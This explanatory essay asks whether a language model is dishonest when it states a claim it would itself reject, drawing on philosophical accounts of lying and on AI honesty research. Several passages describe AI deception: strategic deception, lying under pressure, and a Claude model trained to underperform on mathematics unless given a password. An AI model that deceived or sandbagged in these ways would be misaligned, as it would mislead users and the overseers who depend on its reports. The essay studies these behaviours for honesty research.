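# Is a language model dishonest when it states something it would itself judge false?

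## What is a claim that the model itself rejects, and how common is it?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Most people use one by asking it open questions, but they can also show it a claim and ask whether the claim is true. The way developers build these models doesn't guarantee that the two uses agree. Sometimes a model gives an answer but replies "no" when someone shows it that same answer and asks whether it is true.

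A claim is self-rejected if the model states it in answer to an open question but judges it false when asked whether it is true. Such a claim can be true or false. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives a true example from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. After the words "Olives are a kind of", the model's most likely next word is "fruit", but when asked whether olives are fruit, it wrongly answers no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the original answer was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to rhyme when it had to write in that scheme, and then, when asked, judged that its words did not rhyme.

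Whether a language model might be lying when it asserts something and then denies it a minute later depends on the difference between honesty and truthfulness, which ordinary speech often blurs. Speakers are honest when what they state matches what they believe, and truthful when it matches the facts. A belief is what a speaker takes to be true, and it is an open question whether a language model has any. A clerk who reads out last year's timetable in good faith is honest but not truthful. The reverse can happen when a swindler is wrong about his own goods and accidentally tells the truth while trying to deceive. AI researchers usually call a confident, false answer a hallucination, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) applies the term to any incorrect answer to an open factual question, such as "London" for the capital of France. A hallucination is therefore untruthful,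 but it may or may not be dishonest.

### One set of weights, two kinds of question

The generator is the model when it answers an open question in its own words. The verifier is the same model when it judges whether a given claim is true, and its judgement is the verdict. The two roles use the same weights and differ only in the input text.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives a notation for self-rejected claims, using "validator" for verifier. A template turns an input $x$, such as a sum, into a generator query $x_G$, such as "what is 7+8?" The answer $y_G$ is a sample from the model's probability distribution over possible replies, $y_G \sim p(\cdot \mid x_G)$. Another template combines the input and the sampled answer into a verifier query $x_V$, such as "7+8=15, True or False?" The model's reply, $y_V \sim p(\cdot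 \mid x_V)$, is a yes or a no, and the claim is self-rejected when $y_V$ is no. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8 but labelled "7+8=15" false.

Two features of the procedure can produce a "no" that has little to do with honesty. First, the model samples its answer at random, so it may occasionally give an answer to which it assigned a low probability, and a rejection then reflects only the chance involved in sampling. Experimenters can rule this out with greedy decoding, a setting that makes the model always produce its most probable next piece of text. Second, an answer such as "15" is neither true nor false on its own, so the verifier query uses a template to turn it into a sentence, which may have a reading that the original question did not. For example, a cook and a botanist could disagree about whether olives are fruit without either being wrong, because they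 use the word differently.

Where the experimenter asks for the verdict also matters. In a fresh conversation, the model sees the question and a candidate answer, with nothing to mark the answer as its own, so it judges the claim alone. In the same conversation, the answer appears as the model's earlier turn, followed by a request to check it. The model may then stand by the answer because it has already given it, or reject it because the request suggests that something is wrong. A "no" in the same conversation also retracts the claim to the person who received it, which a "no" in a fresh conversation does not do. Asking in the same conversation is closer to cross-examining a person, but a fresh conversation gives cleaner evidence about the claim itself. The rates of disagreement given below come from verdicts in a separate query.

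### A hundred invented answers

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 factual questions, and an experimenter then shows it each answer in a new conversation.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The generator and the verifier agree whenever the verifier accepts an answer, which happens 66 + 12 = 78 times, so agreement is 78%. The verifier is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, which happens 66 + 18 = 84 times, so its accuracy is 84%. The model rejects 4 + 18 = 22 of its own claims, and 4 of those are true.

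Suppose the verdict shows what the model believed all along. The 66 accepted right answers are then truthful and honest. The 12 accepted wrong answers are untruthful but honest, since the model would stand by them. The 18 rejected wrong answers are neither truthful nor honest, and the 4 rejected right answers are true statements that the model disbelieves. On this assumption, only 18 of the model's 30 hallucinations put its honesty in doubt, but so do the 4 rejected right answers, which a fact-checker would not flag because they are true.

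If the answer instead shows what the model believes, then none of the 100 answers is dishonest, and the 22 rejections misstate the model's view. The table is the same under both assumptions, so we can't infer dishonesty from the number of contradictions without first deciding whether the answer or the rejection reflects what the model believes.

In the table, 18 of the 22 rejected claims are false (82%), compared with 12 of the 78 accepted claims (15%) and 30% of all the answers. In this example, rejection is good evidence that a claim is false, but far from proof.

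### The gap in averages

Researchers more often report a related quantity, the generation-verification gap. It is the difference between how often a model answers correctly and how often it judges answers correctly, measured over many questions. In the invented example, the gap is 84 − 70 = 14 percentage points.

The gap and the number of self-rejected claims are easy to confuse, and a little algebra separates them. Let $R$ be the number of right answers, $a$ the number of wrong answers that the verifier rejects and $b$ the number of right answers that it rejects. The verifier is then correct $(R - b) + a$ times, the generator $R$ times, and so

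$$\text{gap} = a - b, \qquad \text{self-rejected claims} = a + b.$$

In the example, the gap is 18 − 4 = 14, and the model contradicts itself 18 + 4 = 22 times. If the verifier had rejected 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, the gap would be zero, but the model would have contradicted itself 30 times. The gap describes a whole set of questions, while a self-rejected claim is a contradiction on one item, and only such a contradiction can be a candidate for a lie.

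A gap between how well a model produces answers and how well it checks them can also be measured on claims that the model never made. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games, and separately tested whether it would accept the true score and reject an altered one. On games from around 2013, the model produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. The last two figures average 84%, from which Davidson and colleagues subtract the 50% that guessing alone would earn on a yes-or-no question. These results show that the model recognises scores it cannot reliably produce. They don't show how often it would reject a score it had just given, because a model's own mistakes may be the ones that look right to it. The model also rejected one true score in five, which should lower confidence that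 a score it rejects is false.

The same caution applies to *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions. In its results, the gap widens, with some noise, as models become more capable. But each model judged another model's answers, so the gap could widen whether models reject their own answers more often or less often.

Rodriguez and colleagues define the gap more strictly in *RankAlign*, proposing that the generator's and the verifier's scores should correlate across all candidate answers, including those the model would hardly ever produce. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, agrees that poodles are mammals but gives "mammal" a comparatively low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". This mismatch is harmless for the question of honesty, because seldom saying something is different from denying it. In a follow-up, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues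 (2026) point out that a speaker asked for an example of a noble gas will say helium far more often than oganesson while accepting both, and will say "heart attack" more readily than "myocardial infarction". Dishonesty comes into question only when the model states a claim and then rejects it.

### Measured rates

Li and colleagues measured consistency on six tasks in 2023:

- sums with numbers of up to five digits;
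- a puzzle that requires changing one number in an equation to reach a new total;
- trivia questions without reference material;
- harmless replies to harmful questions;
- writing in character for a persona that disagrees with the assignment;
- rewriting a sentence in a given style.

In the obvious test, a verifier that accepts every answer looks perfectly consistent. To avoid this, the researchers had the generator produce deliberately bad answers as well as good ones for the sums, the equation puzzle and the harmful questions, and counted a pair as consistent when the verdict matched the kind of answer requested. For the other three tasks, the verifier chose between two options in random order. Guessing scores 50% under either design.

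GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was consistent 75.8% of the time on average over five of the tasks, which excluded the harmful questions. GPT-3.5 did slightly better at 79.1%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, reached 59.9% over all six. GPT-4's remaining 24% can't be read as a rate of self-rejected claims, because some of those failures are wrong answers that the experimenters requested and the verifier then passed as correct, and others concern which of two sentences is funnier. GPT-4's consistency also varied by task, from 52.0% on the persona task to 95.3% on trivia. Trivia is the closest of the tasks to ordinary factual assertion, and GPT-4 was inconsistent on it less than 5% of the time. That test was probably easier than judging a single claim, since the verifier chose between an answer the model had generated as correct and one it had generated as misleading.

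Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 on nine models, using concepts instead of facts. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept such as slant rhyme, then judged in a separate query whether the text was an instance. The published scores are double the rate of disagreement, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. Halving them gives disagreement rates of 11% overall, 32% for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5, and 1.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Newer models also disagree with themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found disagreement in 17% of a sample of 200 concept tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

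*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the measurement for plain factual questions that best matches the invented table. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, answered 7,227 trivia questions, then was shown each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. The model got 75.5% of the questions right. It confirmed 98% of its right answers and also 68% of its wrong ones. Per hundred questions, it rejected roughly 9 of its own answers, about 8 of them wrong and one or two right. It accepted about 17 wrong answers, roughly twice as many as it rejected. On these figures, the gap is only about 6 points.

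The experiment used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so random sampling cannot explain the rejections. Kumaran and colleagues also showed the model wrong answers that it had not produced. It caught these more reliably than its own, and most easily when they were unrelated to the question. This supports the suspicion that a verifier's record on others' errors overstates how well it catches its own. The rate at which models reject their own answers may well differ for larger commercial systems or harder questions.

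### What a self-rejected claim might be

A claim that the model itself rejects might be a lie. On the standard account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. A self-rejected claim would meet this definition only if the model's judgment that the claim is false reflects what it believed while answering, and if the answer served to mislead. The contradiction between the answer and the judgment doesn't establish either condition.

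A claim that the model rejects might be an honest error. Perhaps the model had no better information when it answered, and formed its verdict on the claim separately, from a new prompt. The claim can also be right and the verdict wrong, as happened with 7+8.

A more specific kind of error is a retrieval failure, in which the model has stored the right information but this form of question does not bring it out. People have the same trouble with a name they can't recall but recognise when they hear it. The Gemma results partly fit this account. When the model had rejected one of its wrong answers, it replaced that answer 97% of the time, but only about a third of the replacements were correct. In the other cases, the model rejected the wrong answer without producing the right one, so it is unclear whether the right answer was stored at all.

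The claim might instead show a lesser fault, such as carelessness. Someone who says something false that a moment's checking would have caught hasn't lied, but we still blame them, though less than we would for lying. A model that can reject its own answer when asked had some way to check it, but gave the answer without doing so.

The same verdict need not apply to every self-rejected claim. In the invented table, 4 of the 22 are true, so in those cases the model answered the question correctly and erred only when it checked its answer.

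## What makes a false statement a lie, and what lesser faults are there?

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying, but most start from the same definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon gives its four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes that it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement is a lie even if that person doesn't believe it. Deception, as philosophers traditionally define it, occurs only if the deceiver intentionally brings someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. People can deceive without making a false statement, for example by saying something true but misleading, or by wearing a wedding ring when they aren't married.

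To illustrate these conditions, suppose someone asks a model when the Suez Canal opened. The question is neutral, meaning it gives the model no incentive or instruction to answer falsely. The model answers 1859, the year digging began, but the canal opened in 1869. In a fresh conversation, the model judges the claim "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" false. It uses greedy decoding, so its answers involve no random sampling.

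### The standard conditions

The model seems to have made a statement, since its answer, taken with the question, makes a definite claim about the canal. But on a common definition of stating, which Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed in 1977, speakers must intend their hearers to take the words in a standard sense. Anyone who doubts that models have intentions could therefore deny that they state anything. That would leave no statement to assess for dishonesty, so it makes sense to read the condition loosely and accept that the model meets it.

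It is unclear whether the model believed its answer was false, because its verdict suggests that it did but the answer itself suggests otherwise. The standard account of lying requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, but some philosophers set a weaker condition. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie if they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. A speaker with consistent beliefs who meets the standard condition also meets Carson's, but a model with no settled view about the canal meets only Carson's. It could therefore lie on his account but not on the standard one.

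The model meets the addressee condition in ordinary use, because a person asked the question. Read strictly, though, the condition requires the speaker to believe that it is addressing a person who can understand the statement. In most experiments a script collects the answers and nobody reads them as they arrive, so on the strict reading even a model that believed its answers were false would not be lying. Some philosophers reject this restriction and allow that someone can lie to a robot, or to a burglar who may not be there.

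The Suez answer shows no sign of an intention to mislead. Nothing in the question rewards a wrong date, and the model gives its verdict in a different conversation, where it has no reason to protect the earlier answer. Training might have favoured confident guesses over admissions of ignorance, but a habit of guessing isn't an intention to make someone believe a falsehood. On the evidence of the contradiction alone, the model doesn't meet this condition, though other evidence could change that.

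### Lying without an intent to deceive

Many philosophers now think that a liar need not intend to deceive. In Carson's example, a student tells a dean that he didn't cheat. The student knows that the dean knows the truth, but he denies cheating because the dean punishes only students who confess. Most people would say that the student lied, even though he didn't expect the dean to believe him.

Philosophers who don't require an intent to deceive add some other condition, because otherwise false statements in jokes and plays would count as lies. Carson requires that the speaker guarantee the truth of the statement, at least implicitly. Jennifer Saul requires that speakers believe they are in a setting where such a guarantee applies. Don Fallis requires an intention to violate the norm against communicating something false, and Andreas Stokke requires a proposal that both sides accept the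 statement for the purposes of the conversation. Roy Sorensen writes that "Lying is just asserting what one does not believe". Critics reply that the student isn't guaranteeing or asserting anything, or that he is being deceptive because he conceals information. Fallis's paper *Lying and Deception* also considers the compromise that philosophers mainly care about lies told with an intent to deceive, even if other kinds exist.

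These accounts make it easier to accuse a model of lying, because an unqualified answer to a factual question looks like an assertion and people rely on it as one. But each account still includes a condition about what the speaker believes, so we can't use any of them to conclude that the model lied in the Suez case until we establish which date it believed.

On an older view, a statement is a lie whenever the speaker believes it is false. Thomas Aquinas held that even a lie told in jest is a lie, but Mahon writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that contemporary philosophers don't defend this position. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* records a similar, more recent view. Ellin counts any statement as a lie if the speaker thinks it untrue, and he treats deception, which includes misleading truths and withheld information, as a separate matter. AI researchers have since revived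 the belief-only definition for practical reasons.

### When the rejected claim is true

The standard account doesn't require a lie to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery, where Gris happens to be. On the standard account, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. Carson, Saul and the *Oxford English Dictionary* add the condition that a lie must be false, so by their definitions he didn't lie.

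A model that answers 15 to "what is 7+8?" and then rejects "7+8=15" would be like Ibbieta, who told the truth by a freak accident, if its verdict showed what it believed when it answered. But someone who believed that 7+8 was not 15, and wanted to say something false, would have endless wrong numbers to choose from and would almost never land on the right one. When a model correctly answers an open question with many possible answers, the most likely explanation is that it had the right information while answering and went wrong in the verdict. True claims that a model itself rejects are therefore unlikely to be lies, even on accounts that allow a lie to be true. The argument is weaker for questions with few possible answers, or with many correct ones, such as what kind of thing an olive is.

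### One answer under four definitions

AI researchers have adapted these ideas in different ways, and the Suez answer comes out differently under each of them.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, follows the standard account, in which a model lies when its statement $S$ differs from its belief $B$ and it intends the receiver to believe $S$. The researchers write prompts in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking the intent behind each answer. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. By that rule, the Suez answer can't be a lie. The model gave "1859" in reply to a neutral question, so the answer is itself the evidence of its belief. If other neutral questions bring out 1869, the model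 has "no belief" on the matter, and Ren and colleagues don't count such cases as lies.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call a statement a lie if the model that generated it believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. A model that names Toronto as the capital of France because a user told it to answer incorrectly has lied, although it probably didn't expect anyone to believe it. An appendix to the post adds that the model need not be aware of the falsehood at the time. On this definition, a model that generally knows a fact but states otherwise because it is temporarily confused is lying. The sign of a genuine error, which is not a lie, is that the model behaves across many contexts as if the claim were true.

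If the model uses 1869 whenever it writes a timeline or works out the canal's age, then its answer of 1859 is a lie under Anthropic's definition, even if it merely mixed up two dates. A model is harder to classify if it always answers 1859 to the open question but always rejects 1859 when shown the claim. Wang and colleagues warn that such a contradiction need not involve a lie, because the model may have different beliefs in the two contexts. But they also write in the same post that genuine mistakes count as dishonest if the model can recognise them as mistakes. These two remarks conflict for many claims that a model states but would itself reject.

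In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception, a narrower and more dangerous behaviour, as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They exclude hallucinations, and also statements that a model knows to be false but makes without deceptive intent. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs because of the effect on an opponent's beliefs. Only the bluff is strategic. To test whether behaviour is strategic, one can change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes too. The Suez answer, as it stands, isn't strategic deception, and if the model gives the date 1859 to both a schoolchild and a historian of the canal,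 that is some evidence against a strategy.

*BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "honesty" much more broadly, to cover whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge, avoids deceit and is consistent. One of its consistency tests closely resembles the verifier's task. The test put 500 commonsense questions to nine models, then asked each model whether its own response was a reasonable answer. The models endorsed between 44.4% (Qwen1.5-14b) and 94.4% (Llama3-70b) of their answers, with GPT-4o at 87%. A different test told the model that it was probably wrong and suggested a random incorrect answer. Llama3-70b, which ranked first on the earlier test, ranked last on this one, keeping only 33.6% of its answers.

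Under *BeHonest*, the contradiction over the Suez Canal lowers the model's honesty score whatever the model believed or intended. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency could be a sign of dishonesty, if models consciously alter their responses, or could come from the way models generate text. They write that their work doesn't separate the two.

| Definition | Must the model believe the claim false? | Must it intend to mislead? | The Suez answer |
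|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, in Ren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not a lie |
| Lying, in Wang and colleagues | Yes, in general, though not at the time | No | A lie if the model generally believes 1869, otherwise unclear |
| Strategic deception, in Smith and colleagues | It must try to cause a false belief | Yes, for some further outcome | Not strategic deception |
| Honesty, in Chern and colleagues | No | No | A failure of honesty |

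Other definitions fall between these. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false, so the Suez answer would not meet this definition. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a model honest if it knows what it does and doesn't know and can express its knowledge faithfully. A model that had stored 1869 and said 1859 would fail that standard even if it could not have done better with the question as worded. A retrieval failure therefore counts as a lack of honesty under the survey's definition, although we wouldn't normally call a person dishonest for failing to recall a name.

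A headline that models "lie" in some percentage of cases is hard to interpret without knowing which of these definitions the researchers used.

### Anthropic's reason for leaving out intent

Wang and colleagues chose their definition with future models in mind, which may know more than the people supervising them, so that nobody can check the models' claims against outside knowledge. They argue that their definition covers exactly those false statements that someone could in principle identify as false with access to the model alone. If a model is wrong and has no information that would correct it, questioning it further won't reveal the error.

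The match isn't exact. The definition includes true statements that the model believes to be false, and these contain no falsehood to detect. Limiting the claim to false statements easily fixes this. A more serious problem is that some falsehoods can be detected from the model alone even though the model doesn't believe they are false. If someone asks for the date of an obscure battle in ten different wordings and gets ten different dates, anyone can tell that at least nine are wrong without knowing the correct date. Yet the model may not believe that any particular date is false.

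A defender could reply that the model would judge each of the ten dates probably false if asked, and that this is enough for belief. But that makes the definition too broad. A model's best guess may have only a one-in-five chance of being right and still be better than any alternative. The model should give that guess when asked for a date, and should also answer "no" when asked whether the guess is true. These replies are consistent, and the model's only fault is presenting a guess as a fact. Calling that a lie treats a poorly labelled guess the same as a claim the speaker is confident is wrong.

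A model may also be only partly able to tell which of its statements are false. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do mathematics like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then had it write the next message in the conversation from the user's side. In these messages, the model called the solution wrong after 77% of the wrong solutions and 40% of the correct ones. Its later judgement therefore helps identify false solutions, but is far from enough to separate them reliably from correct ones.

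Smith and colleagues see some merit in looking for statements a model knows are false instead of deceptive intent. A model has to be able to make such statements before it can lie strategically, and researchers can produce examples of them far more easily than examples of scheming. But researchers still have to find out what the model believes, and a prompt can apparently change that. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it held to that claim so firmly that they thought it had probably updated its belief about itself. Someone who compared its answers with and without the prompt would wrongly have recorded a lie.

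Even a perfect detector would not show whether the model had done anything wrong. An airport scanner is useful because it flags all metal, without distinguishing a knife from a belt buckle. Wang and colleagues write that lies in their sense can be the behaviour a developer wants, and that developers can ignore the flagged statements in those cases.

Their best reply is that a supervisor often doesn't need to distinguish deceit from confusion. If a model tells an engineer that an unsafe design is safe, and would itself judge that answer false, the design is equally unsafe whether the model was deceitful or confused. The engineer may also never find evidence of intent. These are good reasons to flag both kinds of answer, but weaker reasons to give them one name, because they call for different responses. A confused model will probably do better if the engineer asks again and gives it time to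 reason. A deceitful one may defend its answer, and the engineer then has reason to distrust everything else it has written. "Lie" implies deceit, the more serious fault, so people should use the word only when they have evidence of deceit.

### Misspeaking

People sometimes say "Tuesday" when they mean "Thursday", even though they know the right day. Saul's definition of lying excludes a speaker who is the victim of a linguistic error. In ordinary usage, too, this is misspeaking rather than lying, and it is hardly a fault. The "temporarily confused" model in Anthropic's appendix is more like this speaker than like a liar.

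To misspeak, a speaker must have the right message ready but say the wrong words. A model comes closest to this when random sampling picks an improbable word, which greedy decoding prevents. For other claims that a model makes and then rejects, one test is whether it can supply the correction. Someone who says "Tuesday" by mistake will correct it as soon as anyone repeats the word back. Gemma 3 27B could correct only about a third of the wrong trivia answers that it rejected, so misspeaking could account for at most that third.

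### Negligent falsehood

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on belief or intent. It defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have understood this. To judge whether it was feasible, an assessor would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and what standard of accuracy the field expects.

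The same paper redefines "lie" for AI systems so that it doesn't involve belief either. For Evans and colleagues, an AI lie is a false statement that something has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Whether the Suez answer is a lie in this sense depends on how the model came to give such answers. Their definition of honesty, by contrast, is about belief alone:

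$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)).$$

On this definition, an honest system states only what it believes. A system with no belief about the canal would fail this definition if it named any date, but it would not be lying in the standard sense.

A false claim that the model itself would reject fits the description of negligence well. It is usually hard to show that a speaker could have known better, but here we can show it from the model's own verdict, at least when that verdict reflects knowledge and not chance. In the Gemma figures, more than four in five of the answers the model rejected were wrong, and few contexts would allow someone to assert without qualification a claim that is so likely to be false.

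Negligence still differs from self-rejection. Evans and colleagues judge whether an error was feasible to avoid by what contemporary AI systems can do. If better models would have caught the error, a weak model can therefore be negligent about a claim it would itself accept. A single rejection by an unreliable verifier also proves little, so an assessor would want to know how accurate a model's verdicts on the subject are before relying on one.

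### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in his 1986 essay "On Bullshit", described a speaker who is neither honest nor lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, because it serves some other purpose, such as making a good impression. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's errors, since it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, whereas the model produces likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false. They separated "hard" bullshit, in which speakers try to mislead people about their aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least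 the soft kind.

One objection to calling a model indifferent to the truth is that indifference is an attitude. A person who could care about the truth and doesn't is at fault. But if a model has no more attitudes than a thermometer, calling it indifferent only describes how it works and doesn't accuse it of anything. Another objection is that developers now do a lot of training that rewards correct answers, so a model's output depends partly on the truth, as a score of three quarters on a trivia quiz would show.

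For self-rejected claims, the label "bullshit" has a different weakness. It describes the process that produces all of a model's answers, both those it would stand by and those it would reject. Frankfurt would have accepted this, since a bullshitter may say true things. But it means the label can't explain what is specifically wrong with answering 1859 and rejecting it a moment later. The label fits best if we narrow it to cases where the model had information that counted against its answer and that information didn't affect what it said. This is close to what Evans and colleagues call an AI lie, except that the answer need not have been selected for the speaker's benefit.

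### Is there a duty to check?

Calling an unchecked answer negligent assumes that someone ought to have checked it. The case for such a duty starts with the legal philosopher Charles Fried's view that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true. A person who can keep a promise with a moment's effort has little excuse for not trying, and checking a finished answer with a yes-or-no question takes one more short query. The same model may also give the same wrong date to a very large number of people, most of whom asked because they couldn't judge the answer themselves.

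The Gemma results give an idea of what the duty would achieve. If the model had withheld every trivia answer that it rejected, the error rate among the answers it gave would have fallen from about 25% to about 18%. That improvement is worthwhile for a step that takes little effort, but many users would expect more if they were told that the model had checked its answers.

There are good arguments against a duty to check. People don't verify everything they say in conversation, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. A verifier that often rejects true claims would make a model withhold useful answers. Checking also has no natural end, since the verdict can be wrong too and might need its own check. These arguments limit the duty but don't remove it. How much a speaker should check depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely the check is to catch it, so a model should take more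 care over a drug dose than over a film recommendation. A model with a shaky answer can often meet the duty without a second query by saying that it isn't sure.

It is harder to say who has the duty. A model that replies immediately doesn't choose to skip a check, because nobody has given it a point at which to make one. The developer decides whether a second query runs, whether training rewards unhedged answers over hedged ones, and whether the product warns its users. Evans and colleagues hold people responsible for negligent falsehoods. The responsible people are developers who built a system that doesn't robustly aim at the truth, or principals who instructed the system to say something untrue. If misleading outside information caused the falsehood, Evans and colleagues would probably blame nobody, because the statement wasn't negligent.

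They also offer an analogy that suits a model with two conflicting replies. A company's spokesperson tells the public something she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say that the company has lied even though she hasn't. Likewise, we may be unable to find any one part of an AI system that stated what it disbelieved, but the firm that built the system can still be answerable if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood. The analogy supports a charge of negligence better than one of lying, because a company whose press office and records office never talk to each other is careless, and it lies only if someone deliberately kept them apart or decided to take advantage of their not talking.

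The excuse that a model had no opportunity to check is weaker for models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model can write down a date, check it against other information it has, and change it before the user sees anything. If it has room to do this and regularly doesn't, the omission is part of how it behaves, and we can fairly describe it as careless, as we would a driver. Whether it can be blamed or penalized is a separate question. A fine or a lost reputation affects the developer, who can respond by changing the training. Evans and colleagues point out that nobody can hold an AI system to account in the way that a company's employees can be held personally liable for what they say.

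## Why would a model state something it can recognise as false?

A model that wanted to mislead someone might well state a claim it would reject if asked directly, and experimenters can write prompts that push a model to say false things. But models also reject some of their own answers to ordinary questions, where a false answer gains them nothing. The way developers train and test models is enough to produce these contradictions without any wish to mislead. How far this clears a model of lying depends on the cause, because sometimes the model had almost no relevant information and sometimes it had all it needed.

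### Recognition comes before recall

Language models seem to learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it, but this is hard to show with real facts because nobody knows how often each one appears in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a remedy called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained models on them.

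They used four families of open models, each at two sizes: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2. After each pass through the training sentences, they asked the model an open question about every fact ("What is the cure for this disease?") and a verification question, in which they gave an answer and asked whether it was correct. They also asked whether the answer was incorrect, so that a model that agrees with everything would not seem to know the facts. The training sentences contained no questions of either kind.

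In all four model families, at both sizes, verification improved before generation. For a time, a model could verify facts well above chance while almost never producing them. Further training usually closed the gap, and did so faster in the larger models, though the smaller Phi-4 still had a gap at the end. Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification is the easier task. It requires only a choice between two words, whereas generating an answer means choosing a series of tokens from the model's whole vocabulary, and one wrong token can make the answer wrong. A model may therefore have learned a fact well enough to verify it but not well enough to produce it.

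The second phase of training tested forgetting. The researchers took models that had learned the facts and trained them on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models largely lost the ability to produce the invented answers. Their ability to verify the answers declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher level, especially in larger models and in those trained longer on the original facts.

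In the third phase, the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer. When asked the open question, the models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when shown the old answer, they still judged it correct, as they did the new one. Nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer no longer held. For some facts, accepting both isn't a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures. A test on pop charts avoids this problem, because only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the rank a week earlier or later.

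This third result shows that a verifier's acceptance can be weak evidence that a claim is true, and it makes it harder to tell which of two incompatible answers the model believes. It doesn't explain why models reject their own claims, because a verifier that accepts both old and new answers will seldom reject the generator's output.

### Facts that a model has half learned

Outsiders can't control the training data of frontier models, so Davidson and colleagues compared real facts that people write about more or less often. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers for dates between 2002 and 2024. The results fell into three ranges, which have different implications for claims that a model rejects.

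| Coverage in the training data | Open question | Verification | What a rejection of the model's own answer would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Mostly wrong | Near chance | Little, since the verdict is also close to a guess |
| Moderate | Often wrong | Clearly better than chance | Probably a real error, which the model could recognise but not avoid |
| Plentiful | Mostly right | Mostly right | Perhaps a mistaken verdict, since few answers are wrong |

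The last column is an inference from the other three, because the experiment didn't show the models their own answers. More recent events tended to fall in the range with plentiful coverage. Facts about the share index reached that range for earlier years than basketball scores did, and the lottery numbers didn't fully reach it for any year.

The middle range fits the idea of a retrieval failure, and GPT-5.4's record on basketball scores from around 2013 falls within it. Suppose two friends disagree about one of these scores, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each version separately. Davidson and colleagues calculate from the model's accuracy on true and altered scores that it would accept only the right version 70% of the time, only the wrong version 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. The model evidently has some information about the score that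 its answer to the open question doesn't use.

If a false answer comes from this middle range, the charge of lying is weak. To lie, the model would have needed the right information while answering, and the experiments suggest that this form of question often fails to bring it out. It is also harder to call the model careless than it first seems. When Davidson and colleagues set GPT-5.4 to reason for longer, it still answered 45% of the open questions correctly, averaged over the three kinds of fact. It accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, but rejected 61% of false ones, down slightly from 64%.

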